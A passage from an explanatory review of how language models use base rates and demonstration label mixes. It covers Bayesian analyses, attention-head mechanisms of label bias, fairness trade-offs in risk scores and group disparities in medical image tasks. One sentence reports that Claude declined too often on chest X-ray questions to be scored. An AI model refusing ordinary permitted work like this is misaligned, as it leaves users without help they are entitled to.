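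In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. Post-training is the later training, including instruction tuning, that turns a base model into an assistant. The models had to decide whether a human or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts (chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries). Laubrock measured how the models responded to a sentence in the prompt that put the share of AI texts at 20%, 50% or 80%.

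Laubrock analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily the judge gives one of the answers. The first quantity is sensitivity, written d′. Laubrock calculated it from the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

Here z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of 1. The second quantity is the criterion, written c, which measures how much evidence the judge requires before answering "AI":

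c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A judge's hit rate is the share of AI texts it calls AI, and its false alarm rate is the share of human texts it calls AI. Suppose one judge has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 50%, and another has a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 16%. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling the texts apart. But the second calls texts AI much less often, so its criterion is +0.5, while the first judge's is −0.5.

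A base rate contains no information about any particular text, so changing it should move the criterion but not sensitivity. The results roughly matched this prediction. When the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, the criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could not move. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

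The size of the response was much further from the ideal. Going from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16. A judge who made full use of the sentence would therefore raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77 nats, for every text. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm.) These are the average shifts that Laubrock measured:

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
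|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 |
| *Full use of the stated rate* | *2.77* | *2.77* |

Every base model shifted its odds too little, and five of the six post-trained models shifted theirs too much. The correct shift multiplies the odds by 16. A shift of 0.18 nats multiplies them by only 1.2, and a shift of 10.93 nats multiplies them by about 56,000.

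Part of the excess arises because post-trained models generally tend to give extreme probabilities. Their log-odds also varied much more from text to text than the base models' did. The stated rate moved the base models' log-odds by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations of that variation and the post-trained models' by 2.0 to 5.3, a smaller contrast than the table suggests. The shift also depended on the wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 nats in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the sentence named the share of human texts first.

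Giving every text the same answer can be reasonable. The post-trained models could barely tell human texts from AI texts, with d′ between −1.01 and 0.68 on this prompt before it stated any share. A negative value means that human texts tended to get the higher "AI" scores. A judge with so little evidence who learns that 80% of the texts are by AI should call nearly all of them AI.

Laubrock also tried labelled examples, always half human and half AI. With 16 of them, sensitivity rose reliably in eight of 11 model conditions on the chat messages and in four of six on the textbook summaries. A balanced mix favours neither label, so the gain must have come from the information the examples gave about the texts. Examples can therefore affect both factors in Bayes' rule, since their label mix may change the prior odds and their contents may change the likelihood ratio the model assigns to a case.

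### Stated information and written reasoning

The models in these two studies gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, tested newer models both with and without it. Their prompts listed numbers scattered around a hidden average, with a standard deviation of 60, and asked for the next number. Some prompts also stated where the average probably lay, for instance at 510 with a standard deviation of 10. Such a precise statement is worth as much as 60²/10², or 36, of the listed numbers. The best estimate after *n* numbers is then

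(36 × 510 + *n* × average of the numbers) / (36 + *n*)

With four numbers that average 560, this comes to 515, so the examples should barely change the answer.

Without reasoning, none of the five models that could run in this mode got even a third of the available benefit from such a statement. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B each had a typical error within 0.3 of the 9.4 that a perfect calculation would give.

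The researchers then warned the models that the statement had a 10% chance of being wrong. A good reasoner relies on the statement while the numbers agree with it and drops it when they contradict it. The warning reduced the statement's value from about 35 extra numbers to 5.0. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 got the full 5.0 with reasoning, but only about 1 without it.

Nguyen and colleagues cast doubt on the statement, not the examples, so their result does not show whether these models would discount a label mix after reading that someone had picked it by hand. It does show that some current models can weigh two sources by their reliability when the prompt supplies the figures and the models can calculate before answering. Without reasoning, the direction of the error also depends on the task. Nguyen's models relied too little on a stated fact when averaging numbers, while most of Laubrock's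 post-trained models relied too much on one when choosing between two labels.

### Examples against prior knowledge

A loan officer also knows, before seeing any cases, that large debts make repayment less likely. A column's name can give a language model the same kind of knowledge. How many contrary examples does it take to override that knowledge?

*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with textbook formulas in which two inputs have different roles. One formula gives how far a beam bends under a load. Doubling the depth of a rectangular beam cuts the bending to an eighth, while doubling its width only halves it. Depth and width were always equal in the examples, so only the names showed which input had which role. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all with extended reasoning switched off.

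The researchers scored each prediction by which formula it followed: +1 for the real formula, −1 for the formula with the two roles exchanged, and 0 for no preference. With the correct names, median scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.98, depending on the type of formula. Exchanging the names made the median score negative, and neutral names brought it to 0.

Next, in 12 of the tasks, they replaced some of the five examples with ones that followed the exchanged formula and so contradicted the names:

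| Contradicting examples | Score with real names | Score with neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | −0.24 | −0.86 |

With neutral names, five examples were enough for the models to follow the exchanged formula almost completely. With real names, the models' answers fell between that formula and the one the names suggest. Ma and colleagues measure the names' remaining influence with a "prior weight", which is 0 if the names have no effect and 1 if the examples have none. In the bottom row, it is (−0.24 + 0.86)/(1 + 0.86), or about 0.33. Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, it ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash.

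The decline followed Bayes' rule quite closely. In log-odds form, the rule predicts that belief in the real formula after *k* contradicting examples is

log-odds = *a* − *kb*

where *a* is the strength of the knowledge that comes with the names and *b* is the force of each contrary example. The researchers fitted this line to prompts with up to five contradicting examples out of 20, and used it to predict the results for eight to 20. Predicted and observed prior weights had correlations of 0.87 or more in four of the models. DeepSeek-V3.2 fitted poorly.

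A large prior weight can help or hurt. When the examples could not distinguish the two formulas, Gemini 3 Flash's error was 17% and DeepSeek-V3.2's was 46%, because Gemini relied more on its prior knowledge. But a model like Gemini would also be slow to adjust to a real exception. These tests involved predicting physical quantities, so the exact weights may not carry over to loans. Models probably differ there too, so five odd files could override what "debts" normally implies in one model and barely affect another.

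### Groups whose base rates differ

So far, a single base rate has applied to everyone. Suppose instead that 60% of group A would repay and 40% of group B, and that one applicant from each group has a file with a likelihood ratio of 1.2:

- Group A: 1.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.8, a probability of 64%
- Group B: 1.2 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.8, a probability of 44%

Suppose two loan applicants have equally strong evidence in their files, but only the one from group A gets a loan. If group membership adds information that the files don't contain, this policy leads to the fewest mistakes, though many people would also call it discrimination.

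Language models reproduce both reactions. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor before and after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. Their answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives, but they condemned a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way, more strongly than human participants did. The surgery question is a weak test of how the models use base rates, though, because in at least 99% of trials they estimated that no nurses perform surgery. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the base rate doesn't affect the answer.

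Anyone who selects examples for a prompt may have to choose between accuracy and similar approval rates across groups. With ten examples from each group, a bank can match the true repayment rates, with six repaid loans from group A and four from group B, or equalise them, with five from each. If the model picks up group-specific rates from its examples, which experiments with medical images can test, the matched set favours accuracy and the equalised set favours similar approval rates.

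Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue against making equal approval rates, known as statistical parity, the goal. As in the earlier loan example, even a perfect predictor fails statistical parity when base rates differ. Statistical parity also allows a bank to approve qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. Hardt et al. point out that this can happen unintentionally when there is little data on one group. They instead propose equal opportunity and equalized odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies.

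These alternatives depend on the recorded outcomes being right. In Compas, for example, "reoffending" means a new arrest. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates differ more than the conduct does, and demonstrations that match the records reproduce that exaggerated difference. Hardt and colleagues prove that a test using only predictions, outcomes and group membership can't solve this kind of problem, because it can't distinguish between situations that call for different ideas of fairness but produce the same figures.

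### Why accurate scores produce unequal errors

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, the commercial risk score that gave the Compas dataset its name. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. The score's developer replied that the ratings were equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of people rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

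Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the second fact makes unequal errors unavoidable. Take one group, and let *p* be its base rate of reoffending. The argument needs three more quantities:

- PPV, the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend
- FNR, the share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating
- FPR, the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating

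Reoffenders with a high-risk rating make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, and non-reoffenders with such a rating make up (1 − *p*)FPR. By the definition of PPV, the second number divided by the first equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in two groups, but the groups reoffend at different rates, its false positive rate has to differ between them. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. For the first two measures to be equal, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be (0.51/0.49)/(0.39/0.61), or 1.63, times the rate for white defendants. For example, if 60% of people rated high risk reoffend in both groups, and the score misses 40% of reoffenders in both, it wrongly rates 42% of Black non-reoffenders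 and 26% of white non-reoffenders as high risk.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, using three conditions. The first, "calibration within groups", requires scores to be accurate within each group. For example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't have it do too. "Calibration" here is a property of scores, whereas Zhao and colleagues use the word for a procedure that corrects a model's label probabilities.

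The core of the proof takes a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of people with the outcome and *y* the average score of people without it, the same in both groups. In a group with base rate *p*, the overall average score is *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Calibration makes that average equal to *p*, so

*y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*)

If this holds for two different values of *p*, then 1 − *x* + *y* must be zero, so *y* = 0 and *x* = 1. Everyone with the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three can hold approximately only if one of those two cases holds approximately.

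Statistical parity has a similar limit. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains that if the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and each score means the same thing in both, the base rates must be equal.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers any method of producing scores, including human judgment, so it applies whatever demonstrations a prompt contains. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, a bank has to decide which difference between the groups it will accept before it can define a good set of examples. It can't derive that decision from mathematics, because fairness, as Chouldechova puts it, "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

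## What inside the model makes it follow the label mix?

A language model answers by combining information from earlier in the prompt, and much of that information comes from the labels of the demonstrations. More frequent labels contribute more, which is the simplest explanation of majority label bias. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation by changing a model's internal computations while it runs. Other researchers describe the bias statistically, without tying it to particular parts of the model.

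### How attention works

Nearly all the models discussed so far are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them.

In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and gives each of them a share of its attention:

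share of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ⱼ is the match between the query and token *j*'s key. The head adds up the tokens' values, weighted by their attention shares. The shares sum to one, so a token can gain attention only if others lose some.

In the loan prompt, the model computes the probabilities of "approve" and "refuse" from the vector at the last position, which is the colon after the final "Decision".

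### Label tokens as carriers of information

*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps. In the layers near the input, each label token collects information about the demonstration that precedes it. In the later layers, the last position uses that information from the label tokens to make the prediction. The word "approve" after the first loan case would then carry something like "high income, low debts, approved".

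They tested the first step in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion) by stopping the label tokens from attending to the text before them. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the predictions substantially. Blocking it in the last five layers, or for random other words, made little difference. For the second step, they found that the models tended to predict the label that got more attention from the last position.

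In another experiment, Wang and colleagues saved the vectors of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:", then gave GPT-J only those vectors and the new case. Its average accuracy on four tasks fell only from 56.8% with the full prompt to 55.6%. Giving the model the labels and formatting as plain text yielded 40.8%, so the saved vectors must have contained information about the demonstrations themselves. Vectors from random other words gave 31.5% on average, but the best of 20 random selections reached 52.3%, so label tokens are not the only ones that carry this information.

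### Why a frequent label gets more attention

The prompts in those experiments had one demonstration per label. With an uneven mix, the attention formula by itself produces a majority effect. Suppose a prompt has three approved loan applicants and one refused applicant, and the new applicant most resembles the refused one. Let exp(*s*) be 2 for the refused case and 1 for each approved case. The "refuse" token gets 2/5 of the attention and the three "approve" tokens together get 3/5. The last position therefore receives most of its information from the "approve" tokens, even though the closest match is a refusal.

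More generally, if all cases with the same label match equally well,

attention to "approve" / attention to "refuse" = (number approved / number refused) × (match with approved / match with refused)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the ratio of counts in place of the prior odds. A head that adds up matching labels will therefore use the label mix as a base rate, even if nothing in the model explicitly represents base rates.

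### Twelve heads that choose between two labels

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, looked for the heads that do this in Llama-7B and GPT-J. They used five datasets and replaced the real labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models could learn the labels' meanings only from the prompt. Each prompt had two demonstrations per label.

In each model, researchers found 12 "in-context heads", six that support the label "foo" and six that support "bar". Llama-7B has 1,024 attention heads in total. Disabling the six heads that supported the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

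That drop can reflect a shift toward one label, even if the models can still tell the classes apart. When Yu and Ananiadou disabled Llama's six "foo" heads, accuracy fell to almost zero on cases where "foo" was correct but rose from 89.0% to 99.2% where "bar" was correct, because the model now answered "bar" nearly every time. Since these heads strongly affect which label the model chooses, they are a plausible source of label bias.

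In the attention heads, the values encode which label a demonstration has, while the queries and keys determine how much of that information reaches the last position. To study majority label bias, Yu and Ananiadou removed one "foo" demonstration, leaving two "bar" demonstrations and one "foo". In both models, total attention to "foo" fell and total attention to "bar" rose, as the formula predicts.

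They trace recency bias to the position information that queries and keys also contain. In the in-context heads, this information increases attention to later labels. When they removed its influence, attention moved from the later labels to the earlier ones, and accuracy varied 23.4% less across demonstration orders in Llama and 10.6% less in GPT-J. They attribute the rest of the bias to earlier layers, where position also affects what information each token collects.

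They then tried to correct majority label bias by boosting the under-represented label. They took the information that the in-context heads draw from that label's tokens, multiplied it by 0.03 and by the ratio of the larger label count to the smaller, and added it again just before the output. This reduced the change in accuracy caused by a missing demonstration by 29.1% in Llama and 14.9% in GPT-J. But on financial news, the change in GPT-J's accuracy grew from 0.04 to 0.06.

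Most of the bias remained, so the attention deficit in these 12 heads is probably only part of the cause. The partial reduction in bias is also weak evidence about the cause, because adding information about "foo" to the output favours "foo" whatever made that information scarce.

### Many weak heads in newer models

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three newer base models with 3 to 4 billion weights, mainly Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a single place, ran the model on both, and copied internal vectors from one run into the other. This technique, activation patching, shows which vectors carry the effect of the difference. The values at the label tokens carried the effect of swapping the two labels, while the keys carried the effect of replacing a demonstration's sentence with one from the other class. This supports the division of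 labour that Yu and Ananiadou proposed.

The number of heads was very different, however. In Qwen3-4B, about 90 heads take information from the label tokens, and disabling any one of them lowered the log-odds of the correct label by at most 0.09 nats. Disabling 20 together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while disabling 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Most of these tests used arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". With meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", even more heads contributed, and the same is probably true for "approve" and "refuse".

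Adding up attention is also too simple an explanation. In prompts with 12 demonstrations, heads gave more attention to the matching labels when there were more of them, and the attention formula fitted this well. But when Gao and Gao applied the fitted formula to prompts with 18 demonstrations, it overestimated the attention for more than 90% of heads. One head gave the matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. Each head seems to give matching labels a roughly fixed total amount of attention, so extra copies mostly divide the same amount. Much of the remaining attention goes to the first token of the prompt.

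Diminishing returns also appear in models' overall behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the evidence from *N* examples as growing in proportion to *N*^(1−α). If α were 0.5, four times as many examples would provide only twice the evidence. In the same study, adding a vector to the model's internal state changed how many examples it needed to reach the same level of belief, with some directions reducing the number and others increasing it.

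Gao and Gao found about two dozen "brake" heads in Qwen3-4B, which lower the score of the most recent label. Disabling these heads raised the log-odds of the correct label by 1.39 nats on average, but left the model inclined to choose whichever label came last. A model's recency bias may therefore depend on how well such heads offset the extra attention that late labels get.

The label mix may also affect the verdict by a second route. According to Gao and Gao, the feed-forward layers near the output, which process each position separately, favour the label that has appeared most often. But their main prompts had equal numbers of each label, so they did not test this route with an uneven mix.

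### What happens when a label is missing

Some heads may mainly help the model identify the possible answers. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that attend mostly to the demonstrations' labels from heads that attend mostly to the new case. The label-focused heads are more often shared across tasks, which suggests a general mechanism for identifying the possible labels.

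Liu proposes that models treat the labels in the prompt as the complete list of possible answers. This would explain why accuracy on dogs collapsed when all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat". Liu tested the idea by labeling the demonstrations with a mix of five meaningless words, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

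Liu also intervened on attention in Pythia-1B. When a description of a dog followed eight "cat" demonstrations, the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.048. Liu then replaced the attention outputs in three of the model's 16 layers with those from a run on the same description with balanced demonstrations. The probability rose to 0.431, close to the 0.443 with the balanced prompt. This is the most direct evidence that a one-sided label mix acts through attention.

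However, disabling the heads that pushed hardest towards "cat" left the probability of "dog" near zero, perhaps because other heads carry the same information. Giving a few heads the right input can be enough to restore the answer, even though disabling them doesn't remove the bias.

Liu also argues that models work out the right answer and then override it. Liu tested Llama-3.2-1B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vectors in intermediate layers. Around layers 9 to 11, "dog" scored higher than "cat" almost every time, with both balanced and one-sided demonstrations. By layer 14, "dog" never scored higher with the one-sided prompt. But Liu measured accuracy only on descriptions of dogs, so an intermediate layer that leaned towards "dog" for every input would also score 100%. Even with the balanced prompt, accuracy fell to 49% after the intermediate layers.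 This is much weaker evidence than the patching result.

### The label-shift account

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) describes the bias as what statisticians call label shift. The prompt shapes the model's implicit estimates of how common each label is, *p*(*y*), and of what inputs with each label look like, *p*(*x*|*y*). According to the paper, the model's *p*(*x*|*y*) is usually good, but its *p*(*y*) is distorted.

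One reason is that the model has to infer what kind of text it has been given. Four positive film reviews in a row could come from a balanced collection or from a page that contains only praise. Four examples are too few to rule out the page of praise, so the model gives a higher probability to another positive review.

If only *p*(*y*) is wrong, the repair is simple. Let *q*(*y*) be the true share of each label, and *q*(*y*|*x*) the correct probability of a label for input *x*:

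*q*(*y*|*x*) ∝ [*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)] × *p*(*y*|*x*)

Suppose a prompt makes a model treat 80% of applicants as approvals when the true share is 50%. The correction multiplies the odds of approval by (0.5/0.8)/(0.5/0.2), or 0.25. An applicant's probability of approval would then fall from 75% (odds of 3) to 43% (odds of 0.75). The correction is the same for every applicant, so it changes some decisions without changing the applicants' ranking.

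The main evidence comes from GPT2-XL classifying film reviews, with four demonstrations in various mixes and orders. *p*(*x*|*y*) is hard to measure directly, so the study tested how well the model ranked reviews from negative to positive. Its AUC, the ranking measure that Laubrock also used, was typically above 0.95 and changed little with the prompt. The labels it chose were much worse and varied more with the prompt. Their average F1 score, which measures classification quality and here weights both labels equally, barely reached 0.8.

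The study estimated *p*(*y*) by having GPT2-XL write 100 new reviews in the style of the prompt and averaging the label probabilities it gave them. The average probability of "positive" rose with the number of positive demonstrations. It was above one half for every mix except four negatives, so the model also had a bias toward "positive" that did not come from the prompt.

This is good evidence that the model could still rank reviews, but it doesn't prove that *p*(*x*|*y*) was correct, because AUC depends only on the ranking. If a model doubled the log-odds of every case, its AUC would be unchanged, but adding a single constant to the log-odds couldn't correct its probabilities. The assumption also seems to fail for one-sided prompts. Zhao and colleagues' calibration likewise assumes a shift in *p*(*y*), and when Liu applied it to the dog and cat task, a gap of 40 percentage points remained.

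### A theory of uneven examples

*Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2024) mathematically derives the effect of the label mix for an idealised model. Each input is a list of numbers, and the inputs with each label are normally distributed around a centre. The model has been trained on many such tasks, with varying centres and every share of positive labels equally likely. Given a prompt, it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

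With *n*₊ positive and *n*₋ negative examples, the model's odds for a new case *x* are

odds of positive = *N*(*x*) × (*n*₊ + 1) / (*n*₋ + 1)

where *N*(*x*) is the likelihood ratio. The second factor is the base-rate estimate of someone who starts with one imaginary case of each kind. It depends on the number of examples as well as their mix. Seven positives and one negative give a factor of 8/2, or 4. Seventy positives and ten negatives have the same mix but give 71/11, or about 6.5, and the factor approaches 7 as the prompt grows. He and colleagues prove that when one label's share of the examples shrinks towards zero, while its count still grows, accuracy on cases with that label also falls to zero.

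Prior knowledge enters through *N*(*x*). The model estimates the centre of each cloud by averaging what it learned in training with what the examples show, and the training knowledge counts as a fixed number of examples. Suppose that number is 4, and a prompt has 14 approved and 2 refused loans. The model's estimate of a typical approved applicant then rests 14/18, or 78%, on the prompt, while for refused applicants the figure is only 2/6, or 33%. An uneven mix therefore also makes the model rely more on its training for the rare label. This does no harm if what it learned in training is right, but if that contradicts the examples, accuracy suffers until there are enough examples to outweigh it.

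He et al. gave Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B 50 labelled film reviews and varied the share of positive ones from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the models became more accurate on positive reviews and less accurate on negative ones. The theory predicts this direction, but many other theories would too, and the result doesn't test the exact formula.

In one simulation, the model went against the majority. He and colleagues trained a small transformer only on prompts in which exactly half of the labels were positive, including the label the model had to predict. When they then gave it only positive examples, it firmly predicted "negative", which would bring the labels closer to an even split. They call this mean reversion. Whether a transformer follows the majority therefore depends on its training, and ordinary text presumably teaches models that what has been common so far will probably stay common.

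### Where the accounts differ

All of these accounts separate how common a label is from how well the new case fits it, so they predict that a moderately uneven mix mainly changes borderline verdicts, as the earlier experiments suggested.

These accounts differ in how they treat the order of examples. The theory from He and colleagues treats examples as interchangeable, so it predicts no recency bias. The label-shift account can describe recency bias as a change in *p*(*y*), but doesn't explain where the bias comes from. The attention account does explain its origin, and altering the positional information in a few attention heads reduced the bias.

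Only the label-shift account predicts that a model will still rank cases well whatever the label mix. In He and colleagues' theory, the ranking can get worse because the model has few examples of the rare label to learn from. Laubrock's results with balanced examples show that examples can affect the ranking, but they don't show whether the label mix does.

The theory and the attention account differ most clearly when a label is missing from the prompt. Under the theory's formula, going from seven "cat" examples in eight to all eight raises the odds factor for "cat" only from 4 to 9. A description as plain as "barks, fetches sticks" should easily outweigh that, yet the change wiped out Qwen3-8B's remaining accuracy on dogs. The attention account fits this result better, because the heads then have no "dog" token in a label position to copy. But the attention formula alone can't explain mean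 reversion, in which seeing a label repeatedly makes it less likely. That requires heads or later layers that lower the odds of a repeated label, and the brakes in Qwen3-4B show that training can produce heads that do this to a recent label.

The tests of the attention account also provide stronger evidence about causes, because many of them changed computations inside the model. *Generative Calibration* and the tests of He and colleagues' theory on existing language models changed only the prompt and compared the outputs. However, the only interventions on attention that used uneven labels were those by Yu and Ananiadou and by Liu, and none of those involved a model with more than 7 billion weights. No one has tested whether the same mechanism drives the bias in much larger models or in models that reason before answering.

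## Do models learn different outcome rates for different groups?

A model that gives more attention to examples resembling the new case can learn a separate approval rate for each group, even if nothing in the model represents groups. In the 16 loan cases from earlier, six of the eight people in group A were approved, as were two of the eight in group B. Suppose each example from an applicant's own group gets three times as much attention as one from the other group. For an applicant from group A, the approvals then get 6 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 20 units of attention and the refusals get 2 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 12, so approvals get 20/32, or 62.5%, of the attention. For an applicant from group B with an otherwise identical file, they get 37.5%.

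With equally large groups, and examples from the applicant's own group getting *m* times the attention, the difference between the two applicants is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) × group outcome gap

Here that is half of 50 points, or 25. If the model ignores group-related features, *m* is 1 and the difference disappears.

### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Xu and colleagues tested whether models learn different outcome rates for different groups. They used medical images and three commercial models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each example in the prompt contained an image, a question, the possible answers and the correct one. The prompts did not name the patient's group, so the models could infer it only from the image.

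In one task, the models judged whether a skin lesion was malignant. The researchers used 208 photographs of light skin and 207 of dark skin, all with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, and left out intermediate skin tones. They kept 104 for testing and drew the demonstrations from the other 311. About a quarter of the lesions in each group were malignant.

The other task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays of men and women. There were 400 patients to draw demonstrations from and 100 for testing, and half the patients of each sex had the condition. In both tasks, the two groups in the test set had the same true rate of disease, so a perfect model would predict disease equally often for each group.

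Xu and colleagues first varied the overall label mix. They found the near-linear rise in positive predictions described earlier, with two exceptions, both on X-rays when every demonstration in the prompt was positive. They left out Claude's X-ray results because Claude declined to answer too often.

They then kept the number of demonstrations fixed and widened the gap between the groups' disease rates in the prompt. For most combinations of model and task, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions widened too. It reached about 30 percentage points on skin lesions and about 10 on X-rays.

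The 30 points are the largest difference between the groups, not the effect of the skewed prompt. Without demonstrations, Gemini already predicted malignancy about 20 points more often for dark skin. If the skewed prompts increased that difference, a large part of the final difference was there before they were used.

The test sets were also small. With 52 images per skin tone, 30 points is about 16 lesions, and 10 points on the X-rays is five patients out of 50. Each result came from only three runs. Xu and colleagues told peer reviewers in their reply that most of the shifts were statistically significant, but at least one of the X-ray results was not.

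They also argue in the reply that the small test sets matter little here, because they were measuring how often a model predicts disease, not how often it is right. This argument has some merit. The same images appeared at every level of skew, so an unusually difficult set of lesions can't by itself produce a trend. But an uneven prompt mostly changes predictions that were already close to the threshold. A different set of 52 lesions could include more or fewer of these, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

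### Equal rates in the prompt, unequal predictions

In a third experiment, Xu and colleagues gave both groups in the prompt the same disease rate as the test set and increased the number of demonstrations. As they added demonstrations, GPT-4o came to predict malignancy about 10 points more often for dark skin. Because the two groups' rates were equal, the model can't have copied this difference from the demonstrations' labels. On the X-rays, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini developed a clear difference between men and women.

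Xu and colleagues recommend matching the base rates in the demonstrations to those in the target population, both overall and within each group. The prompts in this experiment already did this, so matching base rates is not enough to prevent a disparity.

The group mix doesn't explain the result either. GPT-4o's performance improved on dark skin and got worse on light skin whether the demonstrations showed only dark skin, only light skin, or both equally.

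The measure of performance was the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The F1 score can rise even if a model gets no better at telling malignant from benign lesions. Each group had about 12 malignant lesions in the test set. A model that correctly identifies two of them and mislabels one benign lesion as malignant scores 4/15, or 0.27. A model that calls all 52 lesions in a group malignant scores 24/64, or 0.38. GPT-4o's gain on dark skin could therefore come partly from answering "malignant" more often, and the F1 scores alone don't show how much.

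In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model whose internals they could inspect. As with GPT-4o, demonstrations improved the model's performance on dark skin and reduced it on light skin.

The method tests which visual concepts a model depends on. A second model scores each image for how strongly it shows a concept such as "tattoo". The researchers then find the direction in OpenFlamingo's internal state that best predicts those scores, and calculate how much a small step in that direction changes the probability of "malignant". This takes little compute, so they can test tens of thousands of concepts.

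Two of the concepts that raised the probability of malignancy were "tattoo" and "purpura", a purple discolouration of the skin. The images that activated them most strongly instead showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. The ink is a shortcut because it indicates that a doctor was suspicious, not what the lesion looks like. OpenFlamingo relied on it for both skin tones when given no demonstrations, but only for dark skin when given demonstrations.

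Janizek and colleagues confirmed this by adding ink dots to generated images of plain skin. The dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy for dark skin whether or not the prompt included demonstrations, but for light skin only when it included none. They suggest this is because ink may be distributed differently across skin tones in the demonstrations. A prompt with the same malignancy rate for each group can still contain more ink-marked lesions in one group.

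Here the examples change which evidence the model uses, and the change differs between groups. This is a different process from learning a group's base rate. The dots show that OpenFlamingo's reliance on ink changed, but not how much this contributed to its drop in performance on light skin. Whether GPT-4o does the same is unknown, because the method needs access to a model's internals.

### Does the effect depend on recognising the group?

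Xu and colleagues suggest that the group outcome gap influenced decisions about skin lesions more than decisions about X-rays because models recognise skin tone more easily than they recognise sex from an X-ray. All three models classified skin tone very accurately with no examples. They identified sex from X-rays poorly, so the researchers gave them up to 50 examples and recorded each model's best result, which was above chance but generally well below the accuracy for skin tone.

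A little arithmetic shows why recognition could matter so much. Suppose the two groups are equally large and a model identifies a patient's group with accuracy *r*. It then takes some of the men in the demonstrations for women and the reverse, which shrinks the gap it perceives from *d* to (2*r* − 1)*d*. It makes the same mistakes with the test cases, so the effect shrinks by that factor a second time:

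difference in predictions = (2*r* − 1)² × *d*

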